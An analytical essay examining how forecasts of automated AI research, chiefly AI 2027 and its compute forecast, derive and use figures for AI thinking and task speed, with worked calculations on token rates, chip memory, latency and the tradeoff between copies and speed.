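# Serial speed assumptions in forecasts of automated AI research

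## What a speed assumption does in a forecast

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of the people who build them, and how quickly AI will improve after that. Many of these forecasts include a figure for how fast an AI researcher works compared with a human one. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI progresses from helping with programming to far exceeding human ability. The AI researchers in the scenario work 30 or 50 times as fast as people.

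A figure like "30 times faster" could describe how quickly a machine writes, how quickly it finishes a job, or how much it speeds up a whole field. These three speedups can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same machine.

### Tokens, copies and serial speed

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to generate them in order. It can process the tokens of a question in parallel because they all exist already. But a model that reasons before it answers does so by generating tokens, so its reasoning is also serial.

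*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the speed of one running copy of a model in the simplest case, a single chip with short texts. The time per token is either the time the chip takes to read the parameters from memory or the time it takes to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, the chip has to read 16 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds and one copy can write about 200 tokens per second.

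Bigger models are slower. Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Engineers can spread a model over several chips so that each chip has less to read. But the chips must exchange results many times for every token, and past a certain number of chips, the exchanges take more time than the shorter reading saves. A company then can't get more speed by buying more of the same kind of chip. Engineers can also use techniques such as having a small model draft a few tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which Erdil estimates can halve the time per token.

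A chip can run many copies of a model at the same speed as one. In the example above, the arithmetic for one token takes only about 16 microseconds, and the chip spends nearly all of the 5 milliseconds reading the parameters, which it can then apply to many texts at once. The arithmetic for about 300 tokens fits into the time of one reading, so the chip can run about 300 copies at 200 tokens per second each before any of them slows down. This is the ideal case, and the number drops with long texts, which take up memory and reading time of their own. A company that wants more copies can buy more chips.

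A "copy" here is one stream of text, and one set of parameters in memory can serve hundreds of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts copies this way. An "agent", an AI system that carries out a task on its own, may use several copies, for instance to try the same problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Serial speed is how fast one copy of a model works through steps that must happen in order. For a chatbot, it hardly mattered once answers came faster than people could read them. Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil did this work, points out that human reading speed is no longer a useful standard now that models run in long loops, acting on their own earlier output. Nobody reads most of the tokens they produce, and each step can't start until the previous one has finished.

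### Which parts of research can go faster

AI research is mostly experimental. Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, write code to test it, run the test on a cluster of chips, look at the result and decide what to try next. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 about what happens after AI can code, divides this work into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and forecasters often call skill at it "research taste". Implementation includes writing the code, running it and monitoring the run.

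Faster thinking shortens most of the research process. An AI copy that thinks faster can write code, read old results, argue about them and plan the next test in less time, but it can't speed up the experiment itself. A training run that needs three days on the available chips takes three days no matter who starts it. A fast copy can still save time by finding a bug beforehand or stopping a hopeless run early, but this avoids runs rather than speeding them up.

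In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, one large training run uses most of the company's chips, and teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test its code. If AI wrote the code in almost no time, the weekly run would remain, as would the meetings about its results if humans still held them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such an AI would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole about 5 times faster, largely because computing power for experiments is limited.

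### The chain of quantities

A forecaster who starts from chips and wants to end with a date has to pass through six quantities.

1. **Token rate** is the number of tokens per second that one copy produces.
2. **Thinking speed multiple** is the token rate divided by an assumed rate of human thought. AI 2027 assumes 10 words per second for a human, so a copy at 300 tokens per second would count as 30 times faster, if one token counts as one word.
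3. **Task speed multiple** is the time a human needs for a task divided by the time the AI needs.
4. **Combined labour** is what all the copies together are worth, measured in human researchers. A hundred copies usually add less than a hundred times the work of one, because they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. Forecasters call this loss the parallelization penalty.
5. **Progress multiplier** is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company achieves in one week what would have taken it five weeks without AI, the multiplier is 5.
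6. **Calendar dates** come from dividing human-only time, the years that humans without AI help would need to get from one milestone to the next, by the progress multiplier.

"Software" in the fifth item means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave out progress from buying more chips. The AI Futures Project has since renamed the progress multiplier "uplift", so newer forecasts may use that word.

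Each step down this list needs another assumption. Getting from token rate to thinking speed takes a guess about how fast people think, and getting from thinking speed to task speed takes an estimate of how many tokens a task needs. The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. Anyone can measure a model's token rate today, but not the progress multiplier of an AI that doesn't exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that their figure of 5 "is just a guess".

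### Thirty times faster at what?

Suppose a person spends eight hours on a research task, four thinking and writing code and four waiting for an experiment to finish. An AI copy with a thinking speed multiple of 30 does the thinking and coding in eight minutes but still waits four hours for the experiment. It finishes the task in four hours and eight minutes, which is 1.9 times as fast as the person.

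In general, if *w* is the share of the human's time that goes to waiting and *s* is the thinking speed multiple, then

task speed multiple = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*).

When *w* is one half, the overall speedup stays below 2 however large *s* gets. Raising the thinking speed from 30 to 50 times a person's saves about three minutes out of four hours. If waiting takes up a tenth of the task, a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person finishes 7.7 times as fast. For a task like this, knowing the share of waiting matters more than knowing whether the copy thinks 30 or 50 times as fast.

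AI 2027 would count the copy in the example as 30 times faster than a human. The scenario's first big milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that matches the company's best programmer at 30 times the speed and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the AI must complete tasks in a thirtieth of the time, but need not write or "think" 30 times faster. A footnote adds that they exclude time spent waiting for experiments. On their count, the copy did four hours of work in eight minutes, but with the waiting included it was 1.9 times faster than the human.

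This way of counting is valid because Kokotajlo and Lifland account for waiting when they estimate the progress multiplier. But if someone takes the 30 out of the definition and uses it as if it included waiting, the forecast leaves waiting out entirely and its dates come out too early. Conversely, a critic who reduces the 30 because of waiting, and then applies a progress multiplier that already allows for it, counts the waiting twice.

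Thinking speed and task speed can also differ when a task involves no waiting. A copy that writes 30 times faster than a person thinks, but needs three times as many words to reach the answer, finishes ten times faster.

The ceiling of 2 in the example follows from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Some critics apply the law to AI research as a whole, arguing that if a step that takes 10% of researchers' time can't go any faster, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this doesn't follow. An AI might be no faster at running experiments but far better at choosing them. Each experiment would then be more informative, and the rate of progress could more than double even though half of the process takes as long as before.

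The reply seems right about progress, but it gives little support to the speed figure, because the gain in that thought experiment comes from better judgement. A forecaster who answers Amdahl's law this way needs evidence that AI will choose experiments better than people do, which data on tokens per second doesn't provide.

The copy in the example can start other tasks instead of sitting idle for four hours, so over a week it may finish far more than 1.9 times what a person would. This works only if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments at the same time, and it doesn't speed up a project where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

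### When automation arrives and how long takeoff lasts

Forecasts in this field address two easily confused questions. The first is when AI will automate AI research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, addresses this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The second is how long takeoff will last, where takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. AI 2027 has a separate forecast for each, and its takeoff forecast starts from the superhuman coder.

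In the takeoff forecast, faster research shortens the time between milestones. Lifland gives a simplified example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview. If humans alone would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the next milestone, and the superhuman coder makes progress 5 times faster, the step takes about seven months. With a multiplier of 2.5, it would take over fourteen months. In the published forecast, the multiplier also rises on the way to the next milestone, which shortens the step further.

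Speed affects the forecast date of full automation in two opposing ways. One is that AI systems that can do part of the research already help with the rest, and the more they speed it up, the sooner full automation comes. METR's model represents this help by the fraction *f* of the work that AI does, rather than starting from tokens per second. Human labour *L* counts as *L* / (1 − *f*), so when AI does 90% of the work, each researcher counts as ten, before any allowance for diminishing returns.

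Speed can also be part of the milestone. A superhuman coder must be 30 times faster than the best human coder, and a forecaster who requires that speed will name a later date than one who would accept equal speed. The AI Futures Project's later work puts more weight on a milestone it calls the automated coder, which only has to replace a company's human programmers. Lifland describes this on AXRP as the weaker requirement. Two people who expect the same future can therefore publish different dates for "coding automation" and different lengths for the takeoff that follows.

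The progress multiplier also needs more care before automation than after it. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which replaces the group's AI 2027 forecasts, reports a mistake in the old method for dating the superhuman coder. That method assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted, even though easy ideas run out. A multiplier compares AI-assisted researchers with unassisted ones at the same point in time, facing the same remaining problems, so it doesn't measure whether next year's problems will be harder. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI with a multiplier of a million, which would still make very little progress near the limits of what algorithms can do. The mistake made the old dates too early. The takeoff calculation avoids it because an estimate of human-only time is supposed to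 allow for the problems getting harder.

Lifland expects takeoff to be faster if coding is automated sooner. Full automation within a year would suggest that it took fairly little computing power and algorithmic progress, and that the remaining progress would probably take little as well. Kokotajlo is less sure, and thinks a late start might bring a faster takeoff because companies would have far more chips by then.

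## The speed figures that published forecasts use

Most published figures for the speed of future AI researchers lie between 10 and 100 times a human's, and several forecasts leave speed out. Much of the spread arises because some forecasters compare how fast an AI writes a page, others how fast it thinks, and others how soon it finishes a task.

Forecasters also arrive at their figures in different ways. A derived figure is calculated, usually from the number of chips and the size of the model, and is wrong if those inputs are wrong. A defined figure is part of a milestone, like the requirement in AI 2027 that a superhuman coder work 30 times as fast as people. If AI coders turn out to be only 15 times as fast, the figure stays at 30 and the milestone comes later or never. An asserted figure rests on the forecaster's judgement, sometimes with a sentence or two of support.

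### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips that had trained it. He put the training at 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 10¹² operations per token for Davidson's estimate of GPT-4's size. If the chips are as efficient at running the model as at training it, they can produce about 3 million tokens per second in total. Davidson counted 10 tokens per second as the output of one person, which gave him 300,000 copies.

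In this estimate, Davidson assumes rather than predicts that each copy produces 10 words per second, roughly the human rate, in every generation, so that he can count copies. He expected the count to grow tenfold with each of the next two generations, to 30 million copies of GPT-6, because a company's stock of chips would grow faster than the computing power needed to run each copy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went higher in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Once AI reaches human level, he expects companies to be able to run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and soon afterwards to run them at more than 10 times human speed. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost its users less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and he assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay about flat while companies bought more chips. This supports the 100 million figure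 better than the speed figure, because the price of a token doesn't show how fast any one copy produced it. The term "human-equivalents" is also ambiguous, because if speed and numbers count alike, 10 million copies at 10 times human speed are also 100 million human-equivalents.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a very capable model running on the clusters he expects by about 2027, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He explains in a footnote that he based this range on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models are slower and newer chips are faster, and Amodei judged that the two effects had roughly cancelled out up to then. His range assumes that they will continue to cancel out, so that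 future systems run at about the same speed as those of 2024.

Amodei's multiples are hard to compare with AI 2027's because he measures AI against people reading and writing. A system that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds produces 25 words per second. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need twelve and a half minutes for the same page, so the system writes about 37 times faster. But it is only 2.5 times faster than the 10 words per second that AI 2027 assumes for human thought. The upper part of Amodei's range probably comes in large part from reading, which isn't a serial speed because a model can read in parallel.

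### Agent-3 and Agent-4

In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027 with a model called Agent-3. The company runs 200,000 copies, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

The number 30 refers to both thinking speed and task speed here. In a footnote to that passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that each of the 200,000 copies runs at 30 times human thinking speed. The 50,000 coders finish their tasks 30 times as fast as a person. Each coder is a small team, in which Agent-3 hands parts of the work to other copies or to smaller specialised models. The scenario's figures imply four copies per team. Since each copy already thinks at 30 times human speed and the team finishes tasks at 30 times human speed, the extra copies don't add speed and must be improving the work or making up for wasted effort.

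According to the footnote, however, the team is roughly eight copies, which would make 25,000 coders rather than 50,000. To meet the milestone, a superhuman coder must be cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, so 50,000 coders would be enough but 25,000 would not.

By June, OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of Agent-3. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, the scenario's superhuman AI researcher, at about 50 times human thinking speed. The scenario converts Agent-3's copies into a smaller number of human-level researchers, but it doesn't do this for Agent-4 or give a task speed for it. The "50x" in September is therefore comparable to the thinking speed in the footnote, not to the "30x" in the March definition.

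In AI 2027, OpenBrain's workforce of AI copies thinks at 50 times human speed, so a year passes inside it every week. This figure compares calendar time with calendar time. The copies run day and night, so each one does as much thinking in a week as a person could do in 8,400 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years for that, so a forecaster who counted working hours could call the same copies over 200 times as fast as a person.

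In the same passage, Agent-4 also speeds up algorithmic progress about 50 times, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week. It is a coincidence that this figure matches Agent-4's thinking speed. The scenario presents the speedup as disappointing for a workforce of 300,000 researchers, each better than any human and thinking 50 times as fast, and attributes it to a shortage of chips for experiments.

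The takeoff forecast that accompanies the scenario has no such rise in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the same 30-fold task speed requirement for the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher. Their progress multiplier still rises from 5 for the coder to 25 for the superhuman researcher and 250 for the superintelligent one, because the later systems automate more of the work and do it better.

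Agent-3's speed is harder to interpret because the model passes long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next, whereas earlier models had to write their thoughts down as text. A token carries about 17 bits of information, and AI 2027 suggests that the new method could transmit over 1,000 times as much per step. The model's steps per second can still be measured, but dividing that rate by 10 words per second assumes that each step involves about as much thinking as a word. That assumption might greatly underestimate the thinking in a step or, for routine steps, overestimate it.

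### Where the documents of AI 2027 disagree

The scenario's speeds come from the *Compute Forecast*, which Romeo Dean wrote for AI 2027. Dean estimates how many copies the company can run, and how fast, on the 6% of its computing power that he expects it to use for automated research. He gives his results in tokens per second, while the scenario gives multiples of human thinking speed. If a token is about three quarters of an English word, a common rule of thumb, then 400 tokens per second is about 300 words per second, or 30 times human thinking speed.

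If two documents give different speeds but roughly the same total output (words per second across all copies), they may be describing the same chips in two settings, one with more copies and one with faster copies. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Where the figure appears | Period | Copies | Speed as stated | Multiple of human thought | Million words per second, all copies |
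|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30x | 30 | 60 |
| Takeoff forecast | 2027 | 200,000 | about 400 tokens/s | 30 | 60 |
| Compute forecast, table | early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens/s | 17 | 52 |
| Compute forecast, text | average for 2027 | 300,000 | about 20x | 20 | 60 |
| Scenario, Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | about 50x | 50 | 150 |
| Compute forecast, table | third quarter of 2027 | 500,000 | 360 tokens/s | 27 | 135 |
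| Compute forecast, table | late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens/s | 32 | 194 |
| Compute forecast, summary | end of 2027 | 1 million | 50x | 50 | 500 |

Most of the disagreement is about how many copies to run and how fast each one runs. For both March and September, the scenario has fewer and faster copies than Dean's table. Its combined output is 60 million words per second in March and 150 million in September, against 52 million and 135 million in Dean's table. Given how rough the inputs are, these differences are too small to matter.

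The speed figure in Dean's summary is the most quotable in the document and the least supported. A million copies at 50 times human speed would produce 500 million words per second, which is 2.6 times the total in his own table for the last quarter of the year. Counting every token as a whole word raises the table's total to 258 million, still only about half the summary's figure. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the table averages over three months in which AI is improving very fast and the summary describes the end of them. But both assume the same 6% of the company's computing power, and the table already allows for the best model shrinking to a fifth of its earlier size.

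Dean's remark about an average of 300,000 copies at around 20 times human speed doesn't fit his table well either. The table's four quarters average 450,000 copies at about 25 times human speed. His figures fit early 2027 better than the whole year.

Even a change of setting can affect the forecast. If OpenBrain ran Agent-3 at 17 times human thinking speed, as in Dean's table, Agent-3 could finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best coder only by using a little over half as many words of thought as a person, or by dividing the tasks among copies working at the same time. Either is possible, but the scenario's faster setting meets the definition without them.

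Dean's estimate combines a calculation with an assumption about what the company would choose. He shows how he calculates the range of possible settings from the projected memory of a chip that he expects the company to design for itself by 2027, and from a projected model size of 10 trillion parameters. To pick a point in that range, he writes that he and his colleagues "naively speculate" that the company will care about equally for more copies and for more speed. The figure of 50 for Agent-4 depends on that assumption. A company that cared more about the number of copies could run the same model on the same chips at a much lower speed.

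Some of these mismatches come from how the project was put together. Lifland said on AXRP that the group did much of the compute work early and "basically just ported" it into the scenario. The takeoff forecast came later and mostly set out reasoning the group already had. He added that the compute numbers are easy to adjust afterwards and that small changes to them generally don't alter the story much.

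He seems to be right about that, because the token rates never enter the takeoff calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second to show what a workforce of superhuman AI researchers would look like. When they estimate how much such researchers would speed up progress, they start from the figure of 30 in the definition. If Dean had found 200 tokens per second, every date in the takeoff forecast would be the same. His work helps assess whether a company could afford to run AI that fast in 2027, and therefore whether the milestone is plausible by the scenario's date.

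Agent-3 thinks at thirty times human speed, or 400 tokens per second, which is only four times the speed Dean assumes for 2024 models. In a rough check on OpenAI's use of its own models that year, he assumes 100 tokens per second. By AI 2027's yardstick, those models already thought 7.5 times as fast as a person, yet he describes the automation of research at that time as minimal. Nearly all of the difference between a 2024 model and a superhuman coder therefore has to come from what the model can do with its tokens.

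### The figures side by side

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends such a deal but doesn't present it as its best guess about the future, although it does try to predict what would follow if governments made one. Readers can't assume that AI 2027's speeds would apply to a takeoff in 2030, because Dean based them on the chips and model sizes he expected in 2027 and thought that growth in chip production would slow after that year.

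In the table below, "thinking" means words or tokens per second compared with a rate for human thought, and "tasks" means the time to finish a piece of work.

| Forecast | AI and date | Copies | Speed | What "speed" means | How the forecaster got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4, 2023 | 300,000 | 10 tokens/s, the human rate | Yardstick for counting copies | Copies derived, speed fixed in advance |
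| Aschenbrenner | Soon after human-level AI | About 100 million human-equivalents | More than 10x | Human speed in general | Number roughly derived from cost trends |
| Amodei | Very capable AI, about 2027 | Millions | 10x to 100x | Reading and writing | Asserted, from the speed of 2024 systems |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, footnote | Agent-3, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30x | Thinking | Derived |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, milestone | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | 50,000 coders | 30x | Tasks, without waiting for experiments | Speed defined, number estimated |
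| AI 2027, scenario | Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50x | Thinking | Derived, with an asserted balance of speed and copies |
| AI 2027, compute summary | Superintelligent AI, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50x | Thinking | Presented as derived, but well above the supporting table |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, special chips | AI researchers, 2027 | A smaller number | Up to about 2,000 tokens/s, or 150x | Token rate | Asserted |

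Three of the entries say 2027 and "millions" or "50x", and it would be natural to treat them as independent forecasts that agree.

Two of the figures come from the same project, though, and that project cites Amodei's essay. The figures also no longer agree once they are converted to the same units. By AI 2027's measure, the writing speed that Amodei started from is 2.5 times the speed of human thought, while Agent-4's speed is 50 times.

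### Models that count only total labour

Some of the most detailed quantitative models have no separate variable for speed. In his 2023 report on AI takeoff, Davidson calculates the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by what one worker needs. In one example, AI workers on software research get 10³⁶ operations in a year, and a human-level AI needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power is enough for roughly 3 trillion workers. A hundred billion workers at 30 times human speed would use the same computing power and provide the same total labour, so the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two workforces.

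METR's timelines model does not count AI copies. It uses the share of research that AI does, so a given share has the same effect whether a few fast copies or many slow ones do the work.

A forecaster who leaves out speed doesn't have to guess how a company will run its chips, but still has to guess how fast people think. Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 assumes that a human thinks at 10 tokens per second. If the right number were 5, the same chips would run the equivalent of 600,000 humans. The speed figure in AI 2027 has the same weakness. If humans thought at 5 words per second, Agent-3 would think 60 times as fast as a person with the same chips and model.

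Total labour doesn't determine how long a chain of dependent steps takes. Six million AI copies at human speed provide the same total labour as 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. But if a problem takes 30 months of thinking at human speed, and every step builds on the one before, the fast copies can solve it in one month, while the slow copies need all 30.

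## How a fixed stock of chips is divided between speed and copies

A company with a fixed number of chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean calculates this tradeoff for his projected 2027 chip and model. The chip has as much silicon as 60 of Nvidia's H100s. It has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes per second, 200 times as much as an H100. The model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

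### Why memory limits the token rate

A chip such as the H100 has to read all the parameters again for every token. The caches next to its arithmetic circuits can't store them, because they hold only tens of megabytes (*LLM inference speed of light*, 2024).

The chip also has to read stored results from the context, meaning the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains that a model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. It looks these up and adds the new token's keys and values to the store, which is called the KV cache. All the copies on a chip can share one reading of the parameters, but each copy has its own text, so the chip has to read a separate KV cache for each.

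Dean's numbers imply this formula:

token rate = *k* × *B* / (*M* + *c* × *b*)

Here an instance is one set of the model's parameters in memory, which may be spread over several chips.

- *k* is the number of chips per instance.
- *B* is the reading speed of one chip, 720 terabytes per second.
- *M* is the size of the parameters, 5 terabytes.
- *c* is the stored context of one copy, 0.025 terabytes.
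- *b* is the number of copies that the instance serves.

The fraction's numerator is how much data the chips can read per second, and its denominator is how much they read to generate one more token for every copy.

### Three ways to run the model

At one extreme, each chip runs the model on its own. Dean sets aside room for the 5 terabytes of parameters and 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for context, enough for 440 copies. For each step, the chip reads the parameters and context, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes per second, each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

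At the other extreme, ten chips run one instance that serves only ten copies. The chips together read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each step requires reading about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens per second.

Dean's published figure for early 2027, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, lies between the two. He doesn't state how many chips each instance uses, but four chips and 300 copies per instance would give this result. Four chips read 2,880 terabytes per second and each step takes 12.5 terabytes, so each copy runs at about 230 tokens per second. In Dean's forecast, the company has about 4,000 chips for this work, enough for 1,000 instances, or 300,000 copies.

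The table compares these settings on 1,000 chips and adds one more, with ten chips and 100 copies per instance.

| Chips per instance | Copies per instance | Tokens per second, each copy | Copies on 1,000 chips | Million tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 45 | 440,000 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 300 | 230 | 75,000 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 960 | 10,000 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

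Going from the slowest setting to the fastest makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

Most of that loss comes at the highest speeds. The first fivefold increase, from 45 to 230 tokens per second, reduces total output by only 13%. The last step, from 960 to 1,350, makes each copy 40% faster but leaves a tenth as many copies. The chips take as long to read the parameters for ten copies as for 440. The parameters make up less than a third of what a chip reads with 440 copies but 95% with ten, so with ten copies the chips spend nearly all their time on reading that benefits only those ten.

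The formula also ignores the time chips take to exchange data. If 30 chips jointly ran one instance with 440 copies, the formula would again give each copy 1,350 tokens per second, but 1,000 chips could run nearly 15,000 copies, with no loss of total output. In practice, the 30 chips would have to exchange results many times per token. How much total output the company loses by running copies faster therefore depends largely on how many chips it can link before these exchanges slow them down.

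The formula also comes close to Dean's later figures. If the company keeps 1,000 instances and adds chips and copies to each, it gives 288 tokens per second for the second quarter of 2027, 384 for the third and 450 for the fourth, compared with Dean's 290, 360 and 430. The match requires each copy's context to stay at 0.025 terabytes, even though Dean's model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters by the fourth quarter. A smaller model would normally have fewer and narrower layers, and so would store less per token. If depth and width shrank equally, the context would shrink to about a third, and the same chips could run a million copies at about 750 tokens per second. That is slightly faster than the 50 times human speed that Dean's summary gives for a million copies, which isn't achievable with the figures in his table. A smaller context would account for the gap, though Dean doesn't give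 this explanation.

### Steinhardt's rule

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, derived a simpler rule for the tradeoff between speed and copies in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). To produce a token, a model performs a series of matrix multiplications, about two per layer, and each has to wait for the one before. But engineers can split a single multiplication across chips by cutting the matrix into square blocks and giving each block to a different chip. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a multiplication takes 25 microseconds on one chip and about 6 on four.

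Smaller blocks finish sooner but use less of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A chip uses each number it reads fewer times when multiplying a small block than a large one, so it spends more of its time reading and less on arithmetic.

Suppose the company starts with chips working at full capacity, then divides both the side of each block and the number of copies per instance by *k*. Each chip now has 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic to do but works at only 1/*k* of its capacity, so it finishes in 1/*k*² of the time. Each instance needs *k*² times as many chips and serves 1/*k* as many copies. The company therefore runs 1/*k*³ as many copies, each *k*² times as fast, and total output falls by a factor of *k*. For *k* = 2, it gets four times the speed, an eighth of the copies and half the output.

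In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), Steinhardt applies the rule to a model that he expects to write at five times the speed of human thought. With *k* = 5, it would write at 125 times the speed of human thought.

His example of what this would achieve doesn't follow from the rule, though. He starts with 1.8 million copies that each do a year's work in 2.4 months, and suggests that the company could instead run 360,000 copies that each do a year's work in three days. But with *k* = 5, the same chips can run only 14,400 copies at that speed. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days, and would need the full 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

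For the 30-fold speedup between Dean's extremes, *k* is about 5.5, so Steinhardt's rule predicts about 160 times fewer copies and 5.5 times less output. Dean's fastest setting reduces output by nearly three times that factor, because he stops at ten chips per instance and gets the rest of the speed by serving very few copies. For the first fivefold speedup, the company loses 13% of its output by Dean's formula and more than half by Steinhardt's rule. Steinhardt's figure is higher because his chips have no spare capacity for arithmetic to begin with, while Dean's formula doesn't count arithmetic at all.

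Steinhardt's derivation of the rule also omits latency, the fixed time chips need to pass a message, however short. He puts it at one or two microseconds per multiplication and includes it only in an estimate for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In that estimate, each of 160 multiplications takes 4 to 5 microseconds, which gives 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second.

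Erdil finds that latency stops the trade in practice. On a machine with Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard operation for combining results takes 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte. If each of the 160 multiplications needed one such exchange, the exchanges alone would take 4.8 milliseconds per token and limit the model to about 200 tokens per second, no matter how many chips the company added. Erdil notes that without latency, companies could keep quadrupling the speed indefinitely by doubling the cost per token each time.

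### How sensitive the forecast is to its inputs

Latency is also a problem for Dean's forecast. He writes that he didn't fully consider communication between chips, but is "relatively confident" it wouldn't change his curves much. His model has 250 layers, so by Steinhardt's count it needs about 500 multiplications per token. In the early-2027 setting, reading memory already takes 4.3 milliseconds per token. If each multiplication added 1.5 microseconds of latency, the speed would fall from 230 to about 195 tokens per second, which supports Dean. With Erdil's 30 microseconds, it would fall to about 50. In the fastest setting, even the shorter delay would halve the speed, from 1,350 tokens per second to under 700.

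Dean's imagined chip would probably do better than Erdil's machine because it packs 60 chips' worth of silicon into one unit, so the model's data would cross fewer links. But Dean's confidence depends on a latency much closer to Steinhardt's figure than to Erdil's.

The estimate of how much memory the context needs is another weak point. Dean assumes that an average copy has 20,000 tokens of text and that the model stores 50,000 keys and 50,000 values per token in each of its 250 layers. At 4 bits each, this takes 0.25 terabytes per copy, ten times the figure in the formula. In a footnote, Dean divides this by ten to account for grouped-query attention, a design in which several parts of a layer share the same keys and values. Many existing models use this design, so some reduction is a safe assumption, but the whole forecast depends on how large it is. Without the reduction, the context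 of 300 copies would take 75 terabytes, more than four chips hold.

Context length matters just as much. An AI researcher that reads code, logs and old results could easily have more than 20,000 tokens in its context. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, accepts up to a million. With an average context of 100,000 tokens, Dean's early-2027 copies would run at 68 tokens per second instead of 230.

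Dean assumed a chip that no company had at the time, with twice the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed. If the company used chips that matched his in arithmetic speed but had the H100's ratio, it would have half the memory bandwidth and could run the same 300,000 copies at about 115 tokens per second each.

Dean's description of the chip's memory is also inconsistent. He gives it 360 memory stacks and, in a footnote, 24 gigabytes per stack, which makes 8.6 terabytes rather than 17.8. With 8.6 terabytes, a chip would have room for about 70 copies instead of 440. The early-2027 setting would be unaffected, since its four chips need only 12.5 terabytes in total for parameters and context.

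Dean does not check whether the chips could do the arithmetic in time. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, each running at 230 tokens per second, need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Dean's 4,000 chips can do 4 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision. If they could do four times as many at 4-bit precision, the copies would need 86% of that peak. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean assumes that chips reach about 40% of peak in training. At 40% of the 4-bit peak, each copy could run at about 107 tokens per second at most.

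A sparse model, known as a mixture of experts, avoids this problem because each token passes through only some of the parameters. Dean treats a sparse model with 20 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 2.5 trillion, as roughly equivalent to his 10-trillion-parameter model. It would need a quarter of the arithmetic. But 300 copies working at once would together use nearly all 20 trillion parameters, so the chips would have to read 10 terabytes instead of 5, and the speed would be about 165 tokens per second.

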